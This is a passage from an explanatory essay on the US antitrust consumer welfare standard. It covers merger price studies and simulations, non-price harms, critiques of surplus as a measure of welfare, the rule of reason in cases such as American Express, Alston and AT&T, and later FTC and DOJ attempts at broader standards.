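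An average price effect close to zero doesn't show that mergers are harmless or that enforcement is about right. Companies avoid proposing some of the worst mergers because they expect a challenge, and the agencies block others or make the companies sell parts of the business first. The average can't include the price effects these mergers would have had as first planned, because nobody can observe them.

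Pooling older studies doesn't solve this problem either. The economist John Kwoka pooled them in a 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Vita and Osinski, writing from inside the FTC, reviewed the book critically in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Bhattacharya and colleagues found Kwoka's collection helpful, but noted that it still reflects which studies got published.

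Despite these limits, people who accepted the consumer welfare standard could use evidence to show that Bork, one of its founders, was wrong about the effects of mergers. Bork believed that mergers seldom hurt consumers unless they created a monopoly or a dominant firm. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2014), in *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?*, reviewed the available studies and concluded that his policy was too permissive, because mergers in markets with only a few sellers can also raise prices.

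Price studies have also shown how well simulations predict the effects of mergers. Swedish officials reviewing a merger of two painkiller makers had a forecast that the companies would raise prices by 34 per cent. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* reports that they raised prices by 42 per cent and describes the forecast as reasonably good. Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, tested several versions of a standard model on two American mergers, one that raised prices moderately and one that left them almost unchanged. Some of the simulations came close to the actual price changes.

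*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, compared predictions with actual prices for 101 mergers. The simulations typically predicted larger price rises than occurred, but they identified the mergers with large price changes better than simple measures of market concentration did. Assumptions about competition seem to explain some of the errors. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) reports that the standard method predicted an average rise of 6.66 per cent in one set of markets, mainly because it predicted rises of up to 40 per cent where the merger left something close to a monopoly. A model with more flexible assumptions about how companies compete predicted an average rise of 2.16 per cent, and the standard method's predictions proved too high.

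### Harms that prices miss

The consumer welfare standard covers worse quality as well as higher prices, but quality is harder to track. Suppose the merged company in the earlier example keeps its price at $40 but lowers quality, so that every buyer values the product $5 less. Buyers purchase 55 units and their surplus falls by $287.50, which is more than they lost from the price rise. Price records show no change. Sales fall, but officials would have to show that poorer quality was the reason.

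*A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) proposes a way round this problem. In their model, a merger benefits consumers only if it increases the merging companies' combined revenue, because buyers spend more with companies that offer a better deal. The test allows for changes in quality and product range, and revenue is available from company accounts. But it relies on the model being right about how the companies compete, and on an estimate of what they would have earned without the merger.

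Innovation may matter more than price in the long run. Williamson calculated that a merger that immediately cuts costs by 10 per cent could still do no good overall if it slowed annual productivity growth from 3 per cent to 2. He also thought the evidence linking mergers to innovation was too uncertain to use. It is particularly hard to judge a large technology company's purchase of a start-up. The company may want to eliminate a future competitor, or it may bring the start-up's product to millions of people who would otherwise never have heard of it. Officials usually have to decide before anyone knows what the start-up would have become.

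Free online services raise a more basic problem, because a 5 per cent increase in a price of zero is still zero. Users give up time, attention and personal data instead of money. In principle an economist could put a money value on these, but people disagree widely about what their privacy is worth. Officials can still treat privacy as an aspect of quality. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn, for example, the European Commission worried that the deal would push aside rival professional networks that protected their users' privacy better. The Commission could raise that concern without putting a dollar value on privacy, but nobody could say how large the harm would be.

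Workers and suppliers can lose from a merger even when shoppers don't. A company that dominates the buying side of a market can have what economists call monopsony power, the ability to hold down what it pays. Hovenkamp would protect workers and suppliers under the existing standard, treating "consumer" as a technical term for people hurt by a monopolist's reduction in output. This harm is difficult to measure because efficiency also lowers a company's costs. When Chrysler and Jeep combined, for instance, one dealer could sell both brands, so some dealerships became unnecessary. Hovenkamp sees this as efficiency and suggests checking whether the company goes on to sell more cars. A company using monopsony power would buy less and usually produce less.

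This check is less reliable for labour. Hovenkamp notes that people on very low wages may respond to a pay cut by working longer hours to cover their bills. Total hours could then rise even though the workers are worse off, so an economist looking only at output would miss the harm. Another approach is to look at concentration, since wages tend to be lower where fewer employers compete for workers.

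Pay cuts can also make a merger look efficient when it isn't. Glick and colleagues point out that the basic surplus graph leaves out what workers earn above the minimum they would accept, and they can't tell whether Bork would have counted a fall in those earnings as an efficiency. Suppose the company in the worked example saved its $4 a unit entirely by paying workers less for the same work. The $224 saving would then come out of workers' pay, and the apparent gain of $216 would become a loss of at least $8. Williamson warned that only real savings should count, but a company's accounts don't always show which savings are real.

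Research on these other harms is also less developed. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe large studies of mergers' non-price effects as a new field, with early examples on product variety and bank branch closures. The FTC acknowledges that its past studies don't address some questions academics now raise, and cites 2019 work by Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt on hospital mergers and wages.

### Is surplus a sound measure of welfare?

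Some critics think surplus is the wrong thing to measure, so better data wouldn't satisfy them. The economist Alfred Marshall popularised consumer surplus in an 1890 textbook, but warned that it assumes people's willingness to pay doesn't depend on their income. But a rich person might pay $500 for a medicine that a poor person needs just as much but can only afford at $50. Adding up their surplus gives the rich person's needs more weight. Glick and colleagues argue that if governments kept making decisions this way, the poor would on average become steadily worse off.

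Economists have tried to avoid this problem in several ways. Under the strictest test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if it helps somebody and harms nobody, and few policies pass. A looser test requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. In the 1940s John Hicks replaced Marshall's surplus with two other measures. One is the amount of money that would make up for a price change, and the other is the amount that would have the same effect on a person's well-being as the price change. But the two can give different results, and sometimes they can be used to justify a policy and then, once it is in place, to justify reversing it.

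To rule out these contradictions, economists have to assume that extra income doesn't change how much of a product people buy. Glick and colleagues give the example of someone who buys one $10 pizza a week on an income of $100. Under this assumption, that person would still buy exactly one a week on an income of $100,000. Some economists reply that the two measures are usually close enough for practical purposes, but Glick and colleagues dispute that too.

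These objections are strongest against total surplus, which requires adding up dollars gained and lost by different people. They matter less when a cartel raises the price of the same product for everybody, because we can tell without any adding up that every buyer is worse off, whatever a dollar is worth to each of them. But when a merger helps some buyers and hurts others, for example by lowering prices in cities and raising them in small towns, we again have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses.

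Glick and colleagues also doubt that producing more makes people happier. In American surveys, average happiness stayed roughly flat for decades after 1946 while income per person grew. This seriously challenges the use of national output as a measure of well-being, but it is weak evidence about antitrust, because a national trend can't show whether patients are better or worse off when a merger makes their medicine more expensive.

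Hovenkamp defends price and output as measures mainly on practical grounds. They show whether buyers are getting more or less from a market, and they are easier to estimate than the alternatives, though he doesn't claim they capture everything people value. He also complains that people who want smaller firms even at higher prices have never calculated the cost. Other defenders argue that the standard already covers innovation, privacy and monopsony, and that enforcers concentrate on prices because those facts are easier to establish. The *Microsoft* case in 2001 supports them, since the court didn't rely on a price rise when it condemned practices that threatened innovation. But even these defenders admit that successful cases about innovation alone or monopsony have been rare. In practice, then, the standard protects people best against harms that economists can estimate.

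### Where the measurability came from

A price rise leaves sales records, and everyone agrees that paying more for the same thing is bad for the buyer. Very few other harms are both recorded and agreed on from the start.

Still, the records were not enough. Williamson, in *The Merger Guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice*, dates the introduction of economics into merger enforcement to 1965, when Turner took over the Antitrust Division. More than forty years later, Ashenfelter was still complaining about the lack of evidence on what mergers do. Asker and Nocke (2021), in *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, report that research on both mergers and cartels had advanced significantly in the previous twenty years. Much of the progress in measuring harm to consumers therefore came long after the courts had chosen that harm as their standard.

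Hospital mergers show how much a new method of analysis can affect enforcement. The FTC acted against one merger between competing hospitals or similar healthcare providers in the eight years before 2008, and against twelve between 2008 and early 2015. In *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations*, Balan and Brand (2015) say the increase was closely connected to changes in how economists analysed these mergers, including new simulation methods. Both were FTC economists describing their own field, and other factors may have contributed. But the harm standard stayed the same throughout, and hospitals already had billing records before the increase.

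Higher prices are a harm that economists can count, but it took them decades to turn the figures into estimates that an opponent could check. Similar work could probably make harm to workers much easier to measure, since employers already keep detailed pay records. It is less promising for privacy and innovation, because there is no agreed unit for privacy harm and often no record of lost innovation.

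## Can courts apply the consumer welfare standard?

A harm that economists can estimate may still be hard to prove in court. The difficulty depends largely on how much the challenger must legally prove.

### Flat bans and case-by-case proof

Suppose three paving companies secretly agree which of them will win each city contract. Under the per se rule, a prosecutor only has to prove the agreement, perhaps with emails or a participant's testimony. Nobody has to estimate what the city would otherwise have paid. The rule typically applies only to agreements between competitors.

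The per se category has shrunk a great deal. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, report that courts now usually apply the rule of reason to joint ventures, trade associations and standard-setting bodies. Courts also avoid the per se rule when familiar conduct appears in a new industry or a slightly new form. For instance, some makers of brand-name drugs have paid a would-be competitor to stay off the market. Carrier and Lemley think the harm is clear, but in 2013 the Supreme Court declined to ban such payments outright.

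When the Court described the rule of reason in 1918, it seemed to want judges to consider everything, including the history of the restraint and the purpose behind it. Judges still cite that description. But as Carrier (2019), in *The Four-Step Rule of Reason*, explains, what they actually do is more orderly. The burden of proof passes back and forth between the two sides, in steps that the Court listed in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

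1. The challenger must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the defendant must show that the restraint also helps competition in some way.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger must show that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

At the first step, the challenger can offer direct evidence, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Alternatively, it can prove that the defendant has market power and add some evidence that the restraint harms competition.

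At the second step, courts consider only benefits to competition. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider that argument and told industries with such concerns to take them to Congress, as it recalled in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). Judges therefore don't have to weigh public safety against lower prices.

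The three steps do not include weighing a restraint's harm against its benefit. Suppose a restraint costs buyers $10 million and brings them a benefit worth $1 million, and nobody can think of a less harmful way to get the benefit. Carrier argues that the court must then weigh the two, and that all three authorities the Supreme Court cited for its steps include this weighing. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *American Express* also included it. The Court left it out again in 2021, and according to Carrier and Lemley, the appeals courts now disagree about whether it belongs in the test.

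Judges have good reasons to dislike this fourth step. In 2001 an appeals court considered a hospital's rules on who could perform caesarean sections. The rules kept family doctors out of the local market. The court decided that better patient care made up for any harm to competition, but it had no common unit for comparing the two. Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, says that when courts do weigh harms against benefits, they usually do so cursorily.

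### American Express and the price of a transaction

American Express earns most of its revenue from fees it charges shops. Its fees have historically been higher than its rivals', so shops often prefer customers to pay with another card. Its contracts forbade shops to say so or to offer a discount for using a cheaper card. In 2010 the federal government and 17 states sued, and after a seven-week trial the district court ruled for them.

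Breyer's dissent summarises what the trial judge found. American Express raised the fees it charged shops 20 times in five years without losing a large shop. Its competitor Discover tried to win business by charging shops less, but shops couldn't steer customers towards the cheaper card, so the lower fees brought Discover no extra business and it raised them. The judge also found that shoppers across the economy paid higher retail prices as a result.

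The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 5–4 for American Express, because the plaintiffs had failed at the first step. A card company cannot sell a transaction to a shop without selling the same transaction to a cardholder. The majority therefore treated the transaction as the product and said a higher fee on one side could not by itself prove harm.

Suppose a shop pays a fee of $3.00 on a $100 purchase and the customer gets rewards worth $1.00. The card company keeps $2.00, which is the net price of the transaction. If the fee rises to $3.20 and the rewards rise to $1.20, the shop is worse off but the net price is the same. If the rewards rise only to $1.10, the net price has gone up by ten cents. To tell these cases apart, a plaintiff has to prove what shops pay and also put a value on air miles and other perks.

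The plaintiffs had some evidence of this kind. Between 2005 and 2010, American Express raised its fees by an average of nine cents on a $100 purchase, and it did not spend the whole increase on rewards. The majority replied that nobody had produced a reliable measure of the company's net price, or shown that it was above the competitive level. It added that the number of credit-card transactions had grown by 30 per cent between 2008 and 2013. This is weak evidence that the contracts were harmless, since card use might have grown faster with lower fees. But under the Court's approach, the plaintiffs had to show this.

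The majority's economics is defensible. According to an article published by Competition Policy International (2019), the trial judge looked at only one side of the transactions and so overlooked how weak the evidence of harm was. The Court also limited its approach to platforms where both sides take part in the same transaction. Courts can still analyse newspaper advertising on its own, to use the Court's example, because readers don't much care how many advertisements a paper carries.

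Still, a court could accept that cardholder rewards matter and require American Express to prove them at the second step, where defendants normally justify their conduct. The company knows better than anyone what it spends on its cardholders. By counting both sides of the market at the first step, the Court in effect required the plaintiffs to rule out an offsetting benefit before the company had to prove one existed.

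The decision made the first step harder in another way. The plaintiffs argued that because they had direct evidence of higher fees, they didn't need to define the market precisely. The majority disagreed, at least for restraints between companies at different levels of an industry, such as a card network and a shop. Breyer objected that courts examine market power only as a substitute for evidence of actual effects, so they shouldn't insist on it when they have that evidence.

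### Where cases end

Carrier, of Rutgers Law School, has surveyed how federal courts decide rule-of-reason cases. For the 2009 survey, he searched for every federal antitrust ruling since February 1999 that mentioned the rule of reason, read 738 cases, and kept the 222 that had reached final judgment. An earlier survey covered the years from 1977, and he later extended the count to 2021.

| Period | Final judgments | Plaintiff failed at the first step | Court weighed harms and benefits |
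|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | at least 97% (implied by the totals) | 1 |
| All | 897 | 90% | 26 |

The total for all three periods comes from a brief that the Supreme Court quoted in *Alston*. Carrier and Lemley give 97 per cent for the whole modern era, but that figure covers only 1999 to 2009.

Defendants won 221 of the 222 cases in that middle period. The one exception was a government suit against Visa and MasterCard, which had forbidden their member banks to issue American Express or Discover cards. Of the 215 cases that failed at the first step, 66 failed because the plaintiff hadn't proved market power, and the courts in those cases didn't discuss the restraint's actual effects. Even the FTC lost on appeal when it challenged a dental association's limits on advertising, partly because it had never quantified any rise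 in price or fall in output.

The plaintiffs' position is less hopeless than these figures make it look. Carrier counted only final judgments, which leaves out cases that settled after the judge refused to dismiss them, and such a settlement may be the best result a plaintiff can hope for. Some of the losing cases were probably weak and deserved to lose, but the survey doesn't show how many involved real harm that the plaintiff couldn't prove.

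*Alston* shows what a successful case can require. College athletes challenged rules that American universities had jointly set to limit athletes' compensation. The Supreme Court called this "admitted horizontal price fixing" by organisations with monopoly control of the market. It still applied the rule of reason, because sports leagues need some agreements between teams to exist. The athletes won on education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate school, after years of preparation and a ten-day trial. The Court said proving harm at the first step was "no slight burden", even though the universities' association had hardly disputed the evidence.

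### Can judges follow the economics?

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* by Baye and Wright (2011) tests a common complaint about antitrust trials using 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006, 641 by federal district judges and 73 by administrative law judges. Baye and Wright called a case complex if the opinion contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economist". They used appeals as a sign of possible error, reasoning that a company advised by economists wouldn't pay for an appeal unless it thought the judge had made a mistake.

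The losing side appealed 50.5 per cent of the complex decisions and 26.2 per cent of the simple ones. Baye and Wright also looked at judges who had attended short courses in basic economics, mostly at George Mason University. Parties appealed 22.7 per cent of these judges' decisions and 35.5 per cent of other judges' decisions.

Some of this gap has nothing to do with economics. Appeals from the FTC's administrative law judges go to the Commission itself, and parties appealed 92 per cent of those judges' decisions. Most of these cases were complex, and none of the judges had taken the courses. After controlling for the court, the type of plaintiff and the type of case, Baye and Wright found that complexity raised the appeal rate by about 11 percentage points. Training lowered the rate by a similar amount in simple cases, although the evidence for this was weaker, and had no detectable effect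 in complex ones. Experience with antitrust cases made no clear difference, which suggests that specialised courts might not solve the problem.

An appeal is an imperfect sign of error. Complex cases often involve more money, which can make an appeal worthwhile even when the chance of success is small. Baye and Wright had no direct measure of the stakes. The judges who chose to attend the courses may also have differed from those who didn't. Critics have accused the courses of promoting free-market views, so fewer appeals wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. Still, the study's findings fit a survey that Baye and Wright cite, in which only 24 per cent of 42 antitrust economists thought that judges usually understood the economic issues in a case.

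### Two predictions about AT&T

In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner in a deal worth $108 billion. Time Warner's Turner division sold channels such as CNN to DirecTV and its competitors. The government sued to stop the merger. It couldn't point to a rise in market concentration, as it can when competitors merge, because Time Warner supplied channels and AT&T distributed them. Instead, it had to predict how the merger would change Turner's bargaining with DirecTV's competitors.

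When a channel owner and a television distributor can't agree on a fee, the distributor's customers may lose the channels. Suppose a long blackout at a rival cable company would cost Turner $100 million in fees and advertising. Some of the cable company's customers would switch to DirecTV, which AT&T owned, and might bring it $20 million in profit. If AT&T also owned Turner, the blackout would cost the combined company only $80 million, so Turner could threaten one more credibly and demand a higher fee.

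The government's expert, Carl Shapiro, built a model of this bargaining. It predicted that rival distributors would pay Turner $587 million more a year and that AT&T would save $352 million. After estimating how much of each change the companies would pass on, Shapiro predicted a net cost to consumers of $286 million a year, rising over time.

AT&T's expert, Dennis Carlton, studied three earlier mergers between channel owners and distributors and found no statistically significant effect on the price of channels, according to Bracewell's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vertical Merger of AT&T and Time Warner*. A week after the government sued, Turner offered about 1,000 distributors the right, for seven years, to have an arbitrator settle fee disputes, and promised to keep its channels on air during arbitration. Shapiro's model didn't account for this offer, and a government expert acknowledged that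 doing so would require a new model.

Judge Richard Leon allowed the merger in 2018. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision in *United States v. AT&T* (2019). Leon had accepted the bargaining theory in general but found this prediction unconvincing. According to the law firm WSGR in *Federal Court Upholds AT&T's Acquisition of Time Warner* (2019), the court also saw errors in the figures Shapiro used in the model.

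The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about judges. A judge can notice without advanced mathematics that a model leaves out a promise that could prevent the predicted harm. But three earlier mergers are a small sample, and failing to find a significant price rise in them doesn't prove that there wasn't one. The appeals court didn't settle which economist was right, because it could overturn Leon's findings only if they were clearly wrong. Where the evidence allows two reasonable views, the trial judge's choice stands. The government lost even though merger law is in principle easier on it than the rule of reason, requiring only a reasonable probability of harm.

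### Discipline or false precision?

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard believe it disciplines judges and makes the law more predictable. A judge who has to find harm to buyers can't condemn a company just for being large or tough on its rivals. Carrier disagrees with courts that skip the final weighing, but he too rejects the complaint that the rule of reason is hopelessly vague, because most cases are decided on one question, whether the plaintiff has shown an anticompetitive effect.

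Predictable results aren't necessarily correct, though. In 1966 Justice Stewart complained that the government always won its merger cases in the Supreme Court. Between 1999 and 2009, defendants won almost every rule-of-reason case that reached judgment. A good lawyer could have predicted the winner in either period.

Hovenkamp's *The Slogans and Goals of Antitrust Law* (2023) makes a stronger case for the standard by comparing it with the alternative, protecting the "competitive process". Nearly everyone says antitrust should do this, but Hovenkamp calls the phrase a slogan, because people can agree on it while disagreeing about every actual case. With a goal, people may still argue about whether it has been met, but they know what they are arguing about. Since courts look at price or output in practice, he would make high output the explicit aim.

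Gregory Werden, a longtime Justice Department economist, and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, think that courts cannot reliably trace a company's conduct to its final effects on welfare. They would have judges decide whether the conduct damaged rivalry. Glick and colleagues explain the difference with a sequence borrowed from Werden. Market structure influences how companies behave, which influences results such as prices and output. A court applying the protection-of-competition standard examines structure and behaviour. It asks whether a practice reduced the number of actual or potential rivals, or weakened their ability or incentive to compete. It doesn't examine the results, because it assumes Congress has already decided that competition produces good ones.

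Hovenkamp's point about price and output answers part of this criticism, since judges don't have to calculate everyone's welfare. But *American Express* shows that even price can be hard to measure. Under a protection-of-competition standard, the plaintiffs could have relied on the fact that Discover tried to compete on price and failed because of the contracts, without having to put a value on air miles.

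The majority, however, saw plenty of rivalry in the same market. Visa and MasterCard had introduced premium cards with better rewards, and several million more locations accepted them because they charged shops less. Competition for shops may have weakened while competition for cardholders grew. A judge told to protect rivalry would still have to decide which kind mattered more, and would probably ask whether people were better off. This is the difficulty Hovenkamp has in mind. A standard that protects rivalry wouldn't have made *AT&T* much easier either. The merger didn't remove a direct competitor, so the government would still have had to predict whether Turner's new bargaining power would weaken rival distributors.

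The protection-of-competition standard would therefore save courts the most effort when a practice clearly shuts out a rival but its effect on prices is uncertain, and less when people disagree about whether the practice harmed competition at all.

### A clear test can still be too expensive to use

Administrability depends on the cost of proof as well as the clarity of the law, though both sides sometimes treat it as a matter of clarity alone. Suppose a restraint overcharges buyers in one region by $3 million. The restraint is clearly illegal, and tripled damages would bring a successful plaintiff $9 million. But proving the overcharge would take $5 million in lawyers and economists, and the plaintiff has a one-in-five chance of winning. Even if a winner could also recover all its costs, the average recovery would be $2.8 million, which is less than the $5 million needed to bring the case,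 so nobody would sue and the company could continue the restraint.

The law professor Ramsi Woodcock has made a broader version of this argument about the rule of reason. As Manne (2021) reports in *The Rule of Reason as a Discovery Procedure*, a reply to Woodcock, the argument is that courts have extended the most expensive form of antitrust inquiry to more and more conduct while enforcement agencies' budgets have shrunk. Together, Woodcock argues, these changes have created an exemption from liability that no court ever announced. Some judges and scholars would accept that result because they agree with Frank Easterbrook, later an appeals judge, that wrongly condemning good conduct does more damage than wrongly allowing bad conduct.

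The harm standard accounts for only part of the cost. Carrier and Lemley list other obstacles, including arbitration clauses that keep customers out of court, limits on class actions, and a rule that stops many people who bought through a middleman from suing. A court could adopt a broader definition of harm and leave all of these in place.

Courts can also make harm easier to prove without changing its definition. When two competitors merge, the government can begin with their market shares. If the merger would make the market much more concentrated, the court presumes that it will harm competition, and the companies have to show why it won't. The government had no such presumption in *AT&T*, so it had to build its case from a model.

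## What happened when broader antitrust standards were tried?

Most critics of the consumer welfare standard wanted plaintiffs to have less to prove, but their proposals would drop different parts of the proof.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Suppose a dominant online shop pays every large delivery company to refuse parcels from a new rival. The rival closes, and prices stay the same. Under the consumer welfare standard, the plaintiff must show that prices would have fallen, or service improved, if the rival had survived.

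Wu's 2018 protection-of-competition standard drops that step. He compared judges to referees, who call fouls without working out what the score should have been. The plaintiff would have to show that the shop won by cutting off its rival's deliveries rather than by offering a better deal.

The economist Marshall Steinbaum and the law professor Maurice Stucke proposed an "effective competition" standard the same year. It aims mainly to disperse private power wherever it builds up in the economy. A plaintiff could therefore also rely on the shop's growing power over couriers and suppliers.

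Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago and Richard Posner's son, proposed a market-power test for mergers. If the shop had bought its rival, the plaintiff would have to show that the purchase increased the shop's market power, for example by leaving customers with fewer good alternatives. Glick and colleagues quote Posner as reasoning that higher prices are only one of the harms from lost competition. Others, such as lost innovation or damage to political integrity, are much harder, and sometimes impossible, to measure. Market power would serve as a proxy for all of them.

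An open list of goals is broader still, because a plaintiff might argue that the contracts lowered wages, ruined a small business or gave one company too much political influence. Many supporters of the protection-of-competition standard care about these things too, but they treat them as reasons for having competition law, so a plaintiff would only have to prove damage to competition. If a plaintiff could sue over the goals directly, judges would have no way to decide which goal should prevail, as in *Brown Shoe*.

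The narrower alternatives all depend on distinguishing fair competition from unfair competition, and Glick and colleagues think neither Wu nor Werden has satisfactorily explained how to do this. One test asks whether a company gave up profit to exclude a rival, but companies can sometimes exclude rivals without giving up any. Werden has suggested asking whether the conduct would make economic sense if it didn't exclude anybody. But suppose a phone maker redesigns its charging socket so that phones charge slightly faster but rivals' accessories no longer work. The faster charging gives the redesign some economic sense, yet the damage to competition could be far larger than the benefit. Economists have not agreed on a test that handles such cases without examining all the effects.

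### Khan's argument from Amazon

Lina Khan made the best-known case against the consumer welfare standard in 2017, as a law student at Yale. Her article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, argued that a test focused on short-term prices and output could not detect how Amazon was gaining power.

Khan's main example was predatory pricing. Since 1993 a plaintiff has had to prove both that a company sold below cost and that it was likely to recover its losses later. Courts tend to doubt that companies can recover the losses, because a price rise would attract new competitors. Khan argued that investors were willing to fund Amazon's growth for years without much profit, and that Amazon could recover its losses on other products or from other customers. After the owner of Diapers.com turned down an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30 per cent. A judge looking only at prices then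 would have seen that diapers were cheaper, and not the harm to competition. The owner sold to Amazon in 2010, and Amazon later scaled back its discounts.

Khan also worried that Amazon competed with the sellers who depended on its marketplace and could use their sales data against them. She proposed two solutions. Courts could presume that a dominant platform selling below cost was trying to exclude rivals, and the law could limit the platform's expansion into its customers' businesses. Alternatively, the government could regulate such platforms much like utilities.

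Khan's argument shows how low prices can hide a loss of competition, but not that shoppers ended up worse off overall. If they did, that would also be a harm under the existing standard, though a very hard one to prove. The FTC, with Khan as its chair, sued Amazon in 2023. Its allegations included a consumer welfare claim, that Amazon kept prices high across the internet by punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere.

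### The FTC's 2022 policy statement

The FTC could try a broader standard without new legislation because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that Congress never defined. In 2015 the agency issued a one-page statement of three principles for using this power. According to MacLeod's *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason*, the FTC would promote consumer welfare, use a framework similar to the rule of reason, and be less likely to rely on Section 5 alone when the other antitrust laws were enough.

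Khan and two other commissioners withdrew the statement in July 2021. They called it shortsighted, and the FTC (2021) said it had constrained the agency's power to stop anticompetitive tactics. The three commissioners also complained that the rule of reason made cases slow, expensive and inconsistent. Two dissenting commissioners pointed to *Alston*, which the college athletes had just won under the rule of reason. That case showed that a plaintiff could win, but it had taken years, so it didn't show that the test was quick or inexpensive to use.

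In November 2022 the FTC adopted a replacement policy by three votes to one. It had two main criteria. The conduct had to involve something like coercion, deception, exploitation or exclusion, and it had to tend to harm competitive conditions. The more clearly unfair the conduct was, the less evidence the agency would need that it tended to do harm. The agency would not necessarily have to define a market, prove market power or show that anybody had paid more.

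Supporters saw this as a return to the original law. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan argued that Congress had created new law for the agency in 1914 and that the agency had let it lie dormant. The Sling called the statement "coherent and modest". The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *What Does the New Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Mean for Antitrust?* objected that the statement abandoned both the rule of reason and the consumer welfare standard. A company could also reasonably complain that the word "exploitative" doesn't make clear what to avoid.

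The policy's effect in court is hard to judge. In January 2023, for instance, the FTC used Section 5 alone to make two glass container manufacturers drop their workers' non-compete clauses, but both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. Businesses were still complaining in 2026. Heather (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says the 2015 policy was vague and never tested, and that the 2022 policy failed too. The Chamber's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) argues that the uncertainty raises companies' costs and discourages legitimate competition, and proposes a different approach.

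MacLeod cites the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 to show what happens when the FTC doesn't have to prove harm to competition. The Act protected small shops by limiting the discounts suppliers could give large chains, and the FTC enforced it aggressively for about three decades. MacLeod says this cost consumers billions of dollars, and that enforcement largely stopped in the 1980s once people recognised the cost. This is a serious warning about protecting small businesses from cheaper competitors, but it is weaker evidence against the 2022 policy, which aimed more at unfair tactics than at discounts.

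### The 2023 merger guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC began rewriting their merger guidelines in January 2022. They asked the public about issues such as labour and digital markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They published the final version in December 2023.

Every version of the US merger guidelines from 1982 to 2010 focused on market power and higher prices. Glick and colleagues think the 2023 version moved towards protecting competition, which it defines as rivalry that gives businesses reasons to lower prices, improve wages and working conditions, innovate and expand choice, "among many other benefits". It also makes it harder for companies to defend a merger by citing cost savings. Under the 2010 version, they could show that the savings would prevent a price rise. Now they must show that the savings would remove the threat to competition itself.

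The new market-share thresholds matter more in practice. The agencies now presume that a merger is illegal if the combined company would have over 30 per cent of the market and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would rise by more than 100 points. Suppose two companies have 20 and 11 per cent of a market, and 69 tiny firms have 1 per cent each. The merger would raise the index by 440 points to 1,030. Officials seldom worried about mergers in such a market under the 2010 guidelines, but under the 2023 guidelines they presume that this one is illegal.

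The law firm Dechert points out that the 2023 merger guidelines do not bind courts. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* says that several of the guidelines' 11 fact patterns closely resemble arguments that judges had recently rejected.

President Trump's appointees kept the Biden-era merger guidelines, which many people had expected them to scrap. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson retained them in February 2025, arguing that businesses needed stability when administrations change. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, did the same, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* accused Ferguson of perpetuating an error. In January 2026 the FTC was relying on the guidelines to assess AI deals, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines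 to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026). In March, *Antitrust Undone* (Barnett, 2026) reported that both agencies' leaders still endorsed them.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines' influence on judges is less clear. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (October 2025) said it was too early to tell, partly because no court had yet issued a written opinion in a merger case brought by the Trump administration. In January 2026 the FTC won such a case. A judge stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve because together they would have controlled the only two devices in American trials for treating a particular heart-valve disease. Neither device was on the market yet, so the government could not compare prices, but it could show that the deal would reduce the number of competitors from two to one.

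### The rule against non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops workers from joining a competitor or starting a rival business after they leave a job. In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule banning nearly all such clauses. It estimated that about 30 million Americans had one and that the ban would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year.

The rule never took effect. In August 2024 Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, struck it down nationwide. She ruled that Congress had given the FTC power to bring cases about unfair competition, but not to write binding rules about it. She also found the ban too broad for the evidence behind it. A month earlier, a judge in Pennsylvania had sided with the FTC on its legal authority when she refused to suspend the rule.

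The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would act against individual employers instead. Barnett says the agency appears to have given up writing competition rules altogether. MacLeod had predicted that such rules would probably fail in court, whatever they covered. Courts had upheld an FTC competition rule only once, about fifty years earlier, with a method of reading statutes that they no longer use.

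The agency lost even though it had an estimate in dollars, which many broader theories lack. Economists could compare wages in states that enforce non-compete clauses strictly with wages in states that don't. People could dispute the $524 figure, but Brown's ruling on the agency's power would have been the same even if the figure were exact.

### Workers and authors as sellers

Courts have been more willing to protect workers when a case looks like an ordinary price case in reverse, with a buyer pushing pay down instead of a seller pushing prices up. In 2022 the Justice Department persuaded federal judge Florence Pan to stop Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying Simon & Schuster. The government argued that authors would get smaller advances, the money publishers pay before a book comes out. It did not try to prove that books would become more expensive.

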